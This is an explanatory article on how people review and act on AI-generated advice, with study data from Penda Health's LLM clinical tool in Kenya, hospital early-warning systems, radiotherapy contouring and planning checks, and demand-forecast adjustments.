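Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training plus an internship and usually works without a doctor. In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, which uses a language model to comment on the officer's notes. The first version gave advice only if the clinician clicked a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, and that use rose from 4% to 47% during that time. The paper recommends finding ways to give advice without waiting for a request, because overconfident clinicians may not ask for help.

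Clinicians who did ask the model for advice often ignored it, but they did not reliably ignore harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from mid-2024. Clinicians had left their notes unchanged in 62% of the visits. The model made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool led clinicians to remove a risk completely from their own notes. Penda's earlier internal audit of 100 visits had found no unsafe advice. At the later review's rate of 7.8%, a sample of 100 visits would almost always include at least one harmful recommendation, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards.

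The second version, from January 2025, works without a request. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it runs. When a clinician fills in a key part of the record (the main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on to another field, the software sends everything entered so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

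- Green appears as a tick and means that the model found no concern.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red marks a safety-critical problem, such as missing vital signs. It opens a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing.

Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can then continue without changing anything, so the alert is a soft stop, not a hard stop on the treatment.

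Optional warnings can matter too. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a 4-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Penda changed much of the tool's design after watching clinicians use it. The developers first tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert triggered a new check of a half-written note, which produced another red alert. The developers also relaxed the rules on incomplete patient histories, which had set off too many red alerts. They added the green tick because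 clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

### Unresolved red alerts before and after coaching

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to about half of the clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. For the others, the software ran in shadow mode, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen.

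The main measure of response was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one part of the record was still red when the model last checked it. At first, this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the red alerts were leaving nearly as many problems unresolved as those who saw none.

Penda found that some alerts came too late because the software slowed down as more clinicians used it at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and gave weekly feedback. Managers told each clinician what share of visits they left in red and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. The share left in red then fell to 20% among clinicians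 with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

To measure errors, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits based on the written notes, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the relative reduction in errors among clinicians with the tool, compared with those without it in the same period.

| Type of error | First month | Main period, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
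| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Clinicians were randomly assigned, which supports the conclusion that the tool caused these reductions. The evidence that its effects grew between the two periods is weaker, because the confidence intervals overlap and a rough calculation from them suggests that the larger effects on diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance. The halving of unresolved red alerts is much clearer than its effect on errors. Faster software, new thresholds and coaching were also introduced close together, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

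The same model that raised the alerts also decided whether the clinician had resolved them. Clinicians could have learned to write notes that satisfied it, and their notes did become longer. The physicians who rated the visits provide an outside check. They found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the model's last check of treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For tests, the error rates were 29%, 33% and 31%, so the colour did not usefully indicate which visits contained an error. A service can use this kind of comparison to decide which kinds of warning should interrupt clinicians.

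Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. If that difference is typical, clinicians spent about 47 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, although the tool also prevented other errors in that time. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

### A trial that measured patients' outcomes

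Fewer errors on paper do not necessarily make patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial that tested this, with each clinical officer's patients randomly assigned as a group. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

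Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool but is compatible with no effect. This corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the control group.

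The notes did improve. In 2,000 visits that an expert panel reviewed, clinicians with the tool had higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). The researchers found no sign that the tool harmed patients, although the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Clinicians with the tool also spent about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics, while running the model cost $0.04 per patient.

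These results conflict less than they seem to. Korom and colleagues' published reductions imply that physicians found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool. If treatment fails for only 2% of patients, most of those errors don't lead to a failure within two weeks. A likely reason is that many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. If failures fell in proportion to treatment errors, a 13% reduction would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.7%. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall to 1%. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

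The trial therefore neither confirms that fewer errors helped patients nor contradicts the earlier finding that errors fell. It may also understate the tool's effect, because some clinicians in the control group had probably used the tool already. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians learned from the tool. Over their study, the share of visits in which the model's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and hardly changed among those without it.

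### Better advice or better uptake

The expert panel in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40 and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in only 284 cases.

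Clinicians did not fully follow at least 723 alerts with sound advice. A perfect model could have improved the advice in at most 82 alerts. Even if partial compliance was always enough, clinicians ignored at least 150 sound alerts. For red alerts, clinicians failed to follow sound advice more often than the model gave flawed advice. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement during the trial, whereas the earlier study used coaching and rankings. The two studies also measured uptake differently, so comparing them can't show how much the coaching helped.

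A review of red alerts leaves out the errors the model failed to flag. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in a third of the visits where the model's last check of treatment was green. Getting clinicians to act on more alerts cannot prevent those errors, but a better model might. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because slower reasoning models would have given advice too late, but newer models have long surpassed it. A newer model could find more errors and raise fewer pointless alerts, which might make clinicians more willing to respond. Njeri said she finds the advice helpful about half the time. But replacing the model would not by itself make clinicians follow the sound advice they already receive.

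High compliance is also a poor target if the advice is not good enough. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 patient visits to two Nigerian clinics. Community health workers examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

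The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant gain in detecting malaria, urinary infections or anaemia. The model gave an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

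If workers select advice almost at random, coaching them to follow more of it would add bad changes along with good ones. The Nigerian study also casts some doubt on the Kenyan results, because both Kenyan studies judged errors from written notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. The comparison is imperfect, since the Nigerian workers had less training and were not responsible for the patients' treatment. Part of the problem was the information the model received. Its feedback improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'.

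### Nurses who screen the alerts

A hospital can reduce alert fatigue by having someone outside the ward filter the warnings before ward staff see them. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes how Kaiser Permanente, an American health care organisation, does this for patients at risk of sudden deterioration. Nurses at a remote centre watch the alerts day and night. When an alert appears, a remote nurse reads the patient's chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, and the two review the case together. The rapid-response nurse then consults a hospital doctor about urgent treatment or palliative care. Afterwards, the remote nurse checks the chart to see that staff followed through.

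The system covered 21 hospitals and produced about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two per hospital per day. At that volume, a person can look into each one. Kaiser Permanente (2020) says the remote nurses spare bedside staff unnecessary interruptions.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared patients who triggered an alert under the programme with similar patients outside it. Mortality within 30 days of the alert was 16% lower with the programme (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The researchers did not assign patients or hospitals at random, so this is an association. The programme also standardised the staffing of rapid-response teams and hospital palliative care, so any causal effect would be that of the whole programme, not of the model alone.

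The best-known study of TREWS, a system that warns of sepsis, appeared in 2022. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delaying antibiotics can be dangerous. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals, and the study analyzed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

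That figure shows what happened to patients whose alerts got a quick response, not what would happen if a hospital made its staff respond faster. A team that takes more than three hours to confirm an alert may be overwhelmed, and its patients might do worse with or without the software. The researchers adjusted for many differences between the patients, but they could not rule this out. The analysis also excludes patients without sepsis, so it does not measure how much work false alarms caused.

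### Randomised trials of hospital warnings

More recent trials provide stronger evidence. CONCERN is a model that looks for patterns in nurses' record-keeping, on the theory that nurses check and write more when a patient worries them. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in June 2025, according to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*. The software updates its score every hour and shows a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name, which every nurse and prescriber on the patient's team can see. It doesn't interrupt anyone or require a response.

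Across 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death was 36% lower in units with the icon (adjusted hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). NEJM Journal Watch gives the unadjusted death rates as 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common with the icon. Staff may have noticed patients sooner and moved them while treatment could still help.

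The same increase makes the mortality result harder to interpret. The survival analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. A patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer. If the icon led to more transfers, some later deaths would not have been counted, even if the patients fared no better. The true reduction in deaths could therefore be smaller than 36%.

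| Step | AI Consult | Kaiser Permanente | CONCERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The clinician leaves a key field in the record | The model rates a patient as high-risk | The model updates its score every hour |
| First recipient | The treating clinician | A remote nurse | The patient's whole team |
| Required response | Acknowledge a red alert | Read the chart and contact the hospital | None |
| Escalation | The clinician may leave the alert unresolved | Rapid-response nurse, then doctor | Existing hospital rules |
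| Follow-up | Managers track unresolved red alerts (2025 study) | The remote nurse checks the chart again | Existing hospital rules |
| Evidence on patients' outcomes | Randomised, no clear effect | Association with fewer deaths | Randomised, fewer deaths as a first event |

CONCERN's results suggest that a warning can work without a compulsory click, at least when several people see it and any of them can act. AI Consult's early results show that requiring a click does not by itself ensure that clinicians act on a warning. No trial has compared the two approaches using the same model and patients. A benefit is also easier to detect in hospital patients, who are far more likely to die than clinic patients.

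Two randomised sepsis studies in the 2026 review found that alerts sped up treatment. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, so the alert may have helped mainly by preventing some of the longer delays. The other study, in an emergency department, combined a warning in the patient's record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5). Notifying the pharmacist is a sensible way to remove a delay between the decision and the drug, but the study tested both changes together, so the warning alone might have achieved the same result.

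The evidence that warning systems save lives is mixed. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a 2026 review, covers devices that monitor ward patients continuously and alert staff to changes. Of the 12 studies that measured mortality, five found better survival and seven found no significant change. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a Korean trial in which groups of patients switch to AI warnings of cardiac arrest at different, randomly chosen times.

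### When nobody responds

Kaiser's process specifies who acts next at every stage, but AI Consult leaves an unresolved red alert with the clinician who did not resolve it. Korom and colleagues describe an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen whose clinician had AI Consult. It produced several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The infant died. This was early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. An automatic message to a second clinician might have brought help even if the first never saw the alerts.

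Penda could not escalate every unresolved alert. It records more than 1,000 visits a day, so if clinicians left 20% in red, senior staff would receive over 200 messages daily. By comparison, Kaiser's remote nurses handle about 44 alerts a day across 21 hospitals. A clinic network could limit escalation to a few combinations that need attention within minutes, such as an infant with low oxygen or an adult with chest pain and a fast pulse. Whoever receives the message must also be free to respond and have the authority to change the treatment, or the message only adds to the alerts that people ignore.

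The service should record when each alert appeared, when someone opened it and what they did next. In the infant's case, the software did not yet track acknowledgements, so the reviewers could not tell whether the clinician had ignored the warnings or never seen them. Coaching might help if the clinician had ignored them, but an engineer would need to fix the problem if the clinician had never seen them.

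## Checking plans and forecasts drafted by a model

In most of the workflows described so far, the reviewer accepts or rejects a single answer. A radiotherapy plan or a stock forecast is a draft containing many numbers, which people edit before anyone acts on it. Editing can remove only part of an error. If software draws the edge of a tumour 10 mm from its true position, and a doctor notices the error but moves the edge only 3 mm closer, 7 mm of error remains. An early error also carries into every later step, because each step takes the previous result as given.

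### From a scan to a dose of radiation

Radiotherapy usually involves six steps:

1. Staff take a CT scan of the patient.
2. A doctor or a model outlines the target, which is the tumour or organ to treat, and the nearby organs to spare.
3. Staff add a margin of a few millimetres around the target, because organs move and patients never lie in exactly the same position twice.
4. A doctor prescribes a dose, measured in grays, and software works out beams that deliver it to the target while sparing the other organs.
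5. The doctor approves the plan, and a medical physicist checks it.
6. Radiation therapists deliver the dose, usually over many sessions.

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) introduced a deliberate error in the third step of planning prostate cancer treatment. They used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, designed for clinics in low- and middle-income countries, and entered a margin of 3 mm where the protocol required 4 to 6 mm. The software built plans that met the dose goals for these undersized targets, so a physicist who looks only at a plan's dose figures will find nothing wrong. When measured against targets with the correct margin, the median dose that reached at least 98% of the prostate target fell from 59.0 grays to 56.2, below the protocol's minimum of 57.

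### Doctors' choices when the patient is real

Doctors may judge a draft differently once it will affect a patient. McIntosh and colleagues tested this at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto with a model that drafts treatment plans for prostate cancer. For each new patient, the model finds the most similar of 99 earlier patients and infers a plan from their treatment. Oncologists compared the model's plan with a radiation therapist's, without knowing which was which. Fifty of the patients had already been treated, so the choice had no consequences for them, while another 50 would be treated with the plan the oncologist chose.

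Oncologists chose the model's plan in 83% of completed cases but in 61% of cases where treatment was about to begin, according to *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), a release from UHN, the hospital network that includes the centre. With 50 patients in each group, the true drop could plausibly be from about 5 to 39 percentage points. Overall, the oncologists rated 89% of the model's plans as clinically acceptable, and the model cut planning time from 118 hours to 47.

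The oncologists did not know which plans came from the model, so open distrust of machines does not easily explain the drop. Tom Purdie, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Borfitz (2021), in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, that when the two plans were of similar quality, physicians seemed to choose the one that looked more like their past treatments. The two groups also contained different patients, which could account for some of the drop. Both percentages measure preferences, so they do not show which plan would have been better for the patient.

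A hospital that tests a planning model only on completed cases should expect its doctors to choose the model's plans less often in practice than in the test. Princess Margaret still adopted the model for most of its prostate cancer patients. UHN says building the software took about six months, while getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years.

A newer study from Heidelberg, *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* (Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues, 2026), automated both outlining and planning. The results were clinically acceptable for 86% of 22 patients, and preparation time fell from 87 minutes to about 9. When evaluators preferred the standard workflow, it was mainly because the automated targets were smaller. A target that is too small can leave part of the diseased area without the full dose, and later steps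 will not reveal the error. The automated result was not good enough for about three of the 22 patients, so the workflow is safe only if a doctor can identify such cases.

### How much of a wrong outline survives review

A model's average accuracy is only limited reassurance that its outline is right in a particular case. *Multidisciplinary Consensus Prostate Contours on Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) compared prostate outlines from several models with an expert consensus. Some models had average errors of less than 2 mm, but every model made clinically meaningful errors in some cases.

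Doctors who notice such an error may not correct it. In adaptive radiotherapy, staff take a new scan at the start of a session, and software fits the target outline to the patient's anatomy that day. A doctor then corrects the outline before treatment. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) simulated this workflow with 13 doctors and scans of bladder cancer patients in Essen. Each doctor corrected outlines from three different transfer methods without knowing which method had produced which. The researchers then examined 13 stretches of outline where two of the methods differed by more than 5 mm, and worked out the true position of each stretch from nearby landmarks, such as bone.

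The physicians responded to the errors, making a larger correction to the worse outline in 119 of 169 comparisons. But in 151 of the 169, the outline that started further from the truth also ended further from it. On average, about 70% of the original error remained. The most effective physician left 43% of the error, and the least effective left essentially all of it. Physicians with less than two years of outlining experience left about 12 to 13 percentage points more of the error than more experienced colleagues.

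In this task, a better model would probably reduce the remaining error more than better review would. If an outline starts 10 mm off, the average physician leaves an error of 7 mm and the best physician leaves 4.3 mm. If the software's error were halved to 5 mm, the average physician would leave 3.5 mm. This assumes that people correct the same share of a smaller error. The study provides some support for that assumption, because about 75% of the difference remained after correction over the rest of the outline, where the two methods typically differed by less than 2 mm.

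The margin can limit the harm from remaining errors. After correction, some tissue that belonged in the target still lay outside the outline. With a 3 mm margin, 23% of these missed areas received less than 95% of the intended dose, compared with 15% with a 5 mm margin and 8% with a 7 mm margin. A wider margin protects the patient even if nobody notices the error, but it also exposes more healthy tissue to radiation. These percentages do not apply to whole treatments, because the areas were small and the researchers selected places where the software did badly.

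Agreement between doctors is a poor sign that review has worked, because two doctors who edit the same draft can agree by both keeping its errors. Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, asked two experienced oncologists to outline the same 15 patients by hand and later to edit a model's outlines. The overlap between the two oncologists' targets rose from a Dice coefficient of 0.78 by hand to 0.89 with the model. This coefficient is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes, so identical outlines score 1. But the edited outlines of the target and rectum were generally no closer to an expert panel's outlines than the hand-drawn ones were.

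### Scoring the ways a plan can fail

A hospital has to decide which of these steps most need a check. Radiotherapy departments often use failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways each step could fail and gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. The scores measure how much harm the failure could do (severity), how often it is likely to happen (occurrence) and how hard it is to detect (detectability). The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and usually deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

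Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, tested whether people would catch the failures. They planted errors in an earlier version of the Radiation Planning Assistant and told participants only that they were evaluating how easy the system was to use. The table shows some of the scores. For gaps in an outline, it gives a risk number of 60, the product of the three scores, although Nealon and colleagues list 120. The isocentre is the point at which the machine's beams meet.

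| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk number | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outlines the target wrongly | 5 | 9 | 6 | 270 | Not in the final test |
| CT scan cuts off part of the patient | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 | At least four of five therapists rejected the scan |
| Wrong prescription | 9 | 6 | 3 | 162 | All four trainee doctors found it |
| Isocentre in the wrong place | 9 | 3 | 3 | 81 | At least four of five therapists rejected the scan |
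| Gaps in an outline | 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | Every physicist missed it |
| Wrong lymph nodes selected for treatment | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 | Two of four trainee doctors missed it |

The detectability scores were a poor guide to what people found. Choosing the wrong lymph nodes had the lowest score, meaning the team expected reviewers to notice it easily, but half the trainees missed it. The cut-off scan had the highest score, and nearly all the therapists caught it. One therapist described every planted error aloud but was distracted and approved all the scans.

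The trainees said they missed errors because a list on the request form was crowded. After a redesign, five new trainees found every error, compared with 75% before. With so few people, that improvement could be due to chance, but making the form clearer takes little effort. The physicists missed gaps in an outline because they were not used to being responsible for outlines. Nealon and colleagues decided not to count the physicists' review as a check on outlines and gave that job to the radiation oncologists.

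Multiplying the scores can also give a dangerous failure a relatively low risk number. A misplaced isocentre can send radiation into the wrong part of the body, but its risk number is less than a third of that for a wrong target outline because the misplacement is rarer and easier to see. A hospital could avoid this by requiring a separate check for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk number.

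The largest recent analysis of automation, *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow* (De Kerf, Barragan-Montero and colleagues, 2025), asked teams at eight European centres to score the risks of a hypothetical workflow in which software does everything between the scan and a final review by a doctor and a physicist. On a rescaled range where 1 is the highest possible risk, the final human review scored 0.46, automatic outlining 0.44, automatic planning 0.25 and the software that links the steps 0.07. The scores varied widely between centres, so the order of the top two means little, but the teams evidently considered the human review about as risky as automatic outlining, one of the steps it was meant to check.

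Their comments mention that staff who no longer outline or plan for themselves lose skill. De Kerf and colleagues also argue that medium-sized errors are the main concern in the final review, because large ones are obvious and small ones do little harm. An outline that is 5 mm off in one corner can look reasonable and still leave part of a tumour with too little radiation.

These scores are opinions that depend on the team's assumptions. Wrong outlines had the highest risk numbers in a 2016 report by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, which assumed that no checks were in place. *Failure mode and effect analysis for linear accelerator‐based paraspinal stereotactic body radiotherapy* (2021) ranked them much lower at a clinic that reviewed outlines in weekly meetings. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (2019) warns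 that such an analysis may not reflect the true risk and calls for continued monitoring.

Experience can also change the ranking of risks. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (2024) describes a department that repeated its analysis after a year of adaptive radiotherapy with AI. The highest risk was then that the usual doctor would be unexpectedly absent and the replacement would know less about how to outline that particular patient. Better notes on each patient's outline would reduce that risk without any change to the model.

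### What radiotherapy checks find in practice

Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012), in *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, estimated how many errors each of 15 common checks could detect. Staff at two clinics had reported 4,407 incidents, of which 292 could have been severe. For each of these 292, the researchers judged which checks could have detected the error. A physicist's review of the plan before treatment could have detected 63%, and no other check reached 50%. Seven checks together could have detected 97%, and adding more did not increase that share.

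Those are the errors a check could find if the reviewer missed nothing detectable. *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (Gopan, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) reports that physicists caught 47 (38%) of the 125 potentially serious errors that passed through their review and were detectable there. The true rate could be lower, because a reporting system contains only errors that someone eventually noticed, or higher if physicists often fixed errors without reporting them.

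Physicists did better with planted errors. In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness* (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, 2018), eight physicists reviewed mock treatment charts and found 67% of the errors (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%). Detection varied widely by type of error. The physicists found 92% of the planned doses that differed from the prescription, but none of the plans based on the wrong CT scan (95% confidence interval 0% to 39%). A physicist can detect a wrong dose by comparing two numbers, whereas a plan based on the wrong scan may be entirely consistent with that scan.

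The 2026 experiment by Court and colleagues found a similar contrast in fully automated plans. Five physicists reviewed 20 plans, five of which contained planted errors. The physicists found 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never questioned a correct one. Two of them did not comment on margins, so they missed all four wrong margins. The other three found all four but also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans with correct margins. If one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, those three would raise an average of about 64 false flags for each real error, and colleagues would soon stop taking the flags seriously.

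The researchers tried to make wrong margins easier to spot. In half of the plans, the target's label stated whether the margin was standard, but this made no difference, possibly because nobody expected to find the information there. Adding a reference outline did not help either. Margins are hard to measure in three dimensions, and different planning programs draw slightly different expansions from the same instruction, so a physicist who recreates the margin may see a discrepancy even when the original is correct.

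Other aids have worked better. *Development and validation of a checklist* (2022) reports that a checklist for automated plans raised the share of errors physicists detected from 68% to 88%. Software can also do some of the checking. According to *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* (2016), reference-dose errors found at physics review fell by 67% after a hospital added an automated checker earlier in the process. Prescription errors remained common because staff still copied prescriptions by hand.

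Automated checks can also follow human review. A tool described in *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* (2026) found errors in about 27% to 47% of charts that physicists had already checked, depending on the physicist. The errors included gaps in outlines, and the rates do not show how many errors would have harmed a patient.

The physicists in the 2026 experiment preferred preventing margin errors to detecting them. Their first choice was for each hospital to set default margins, so that nobody has to type them in. Their second was an alert that appears when someone changes a default, while a mistake is still easy to undo. The developers of the Radiation Planning Assistant are making both changes. The physicists ranked the options in a group discussion, and nobody has yet tested whether these changes reduce errors.

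### Three checks and one wrong outline

Hospitals tolerate imperfect checks because they use several. Suppose three checks catch 60%, 50% and 40% of errors. If the checks are independent, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12% of errors get past all three, so together they catch 88%.

Now suppose that 30 of every 100 errors are wrong outlines, and that all three checks compare the plan with the outline without checking the outline against the scan. None can detect those 30. To keep their overall rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, they must catch 86%, 71% and 57% of the other 70 errors. Together they miss about one of the 70, so they catch 69 of the 100 errors instead of 88.

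| How the checks overlap | Caught out of 100 errors | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 88 | 12 |
| None can detect the 30 wrong outlines | 69 | 31 |
| The second and third find only errors that the first also finds | 60 | 40 |

A hospital that knows only the three separate rates cannot tell which row describes its own checks, and the row affects which improvement would help most. In the middle row, if all three checks found every error other than wrong outlines, they would catch about one more error in every 100. A new check that compares the outline with the scan and finds half of the wrong outlines would catch 15 more in every 100.

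Adding reviewers who edit the same draft may achieve much less. Guberina and colleagues merged the corrected outlines of all 13 physicians into a consensus, which still contained about 62% of the software's original error. This was not clearly better than the 70% that the physicians left on average. Merging can cancel out individual mistakes, but the physicians had all started from the same wrong outline and corrected it in the same direction, but not far enough.

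A second doctor could provide a more independent check by outlining part of the target without seeing the draft. Automation saved 78 minutes per patient in the Heidelberg study, so spending ten minutes on an independent outline of the riskiest areas would use about an eighth of the time saved. A second model could also flag places where its outline differs from the first model's, but the two models may make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar scans.

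Reviewers should check the outline before anyone calculates a dose, because correcting it later means making a new plan. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* (2022) describes a clinic where daily meetings to review outlines caught errors before planning began. It cites a blinded study in which traditional weekly meetings to review finished plans caught only 55% of simulated errors.

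### Which changes to a forecast help

Demand planning follows similar steps. Software forecasts how much of each product customers will want, planners adjust the forecast, and the company orders stock to match. An inflated forecast can lead to excess orders, full warehouses and, for fresh food, waste. Unlike doctors, planners usually learn within weeks what the right number was, which makes their changes much easier to evaluate.

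*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes the most common forecasting arrangement at the time. A simple statistical method extrapolated each product's past sales, and planners then changed the result to account for exceptional circumstances they knew about but the software had no data on, such as a promotion planned for the next month.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At three of the companies, planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

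The value of a change also depends on the product. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profitability by almost 6% overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. Past sales are a poor guide to a growing product, so merchants are more likely to have useful information that the tool lacks.

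### Turning the findings into rules

A change improves a forecast if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the forecast's error. If the software predicts sales of 1,000 and customers buy 1,100, any increase of less than 200 helps. Let x be the size of a change and p the probability that its direction is right. As long as x is no larger than the software's error, a right change reduces the error by x and a wrong one increases it by x, so the expected improvement is:

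(2p − 1)·x

A planner who changes a forecast by 20 units and is right about the direction 55% of the time improves it by an average of two units. At two minutes each, 500 such changes take almost 17 hours. A planner who adds 300 units for a promotion and is right 90% of the time improves the forecast by an average of 240 units, if the software's forecast was at least 300 units too low whenever the planner was right. Small changes are therefore rarely worth the time, and they make forecasts worse on average if planners are right less than half the time.

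| Rule | Reason | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bar changes below a minimum size | They often reduce accuracy and take up time | Planners may inflate a change to get past the minimum |
| Require a specific reason for an increase | Increases go in the wrong direction more often than cuts | Demand can grow without an event that anyone can name |
| Scale down increases by a fixed share | Planners tend to be too optimistic | The right share varies by planner and product |
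| Give planners more freedom with growing products | Past sales tell the software little about them | Enthusiasm for a new product can bias planners too |

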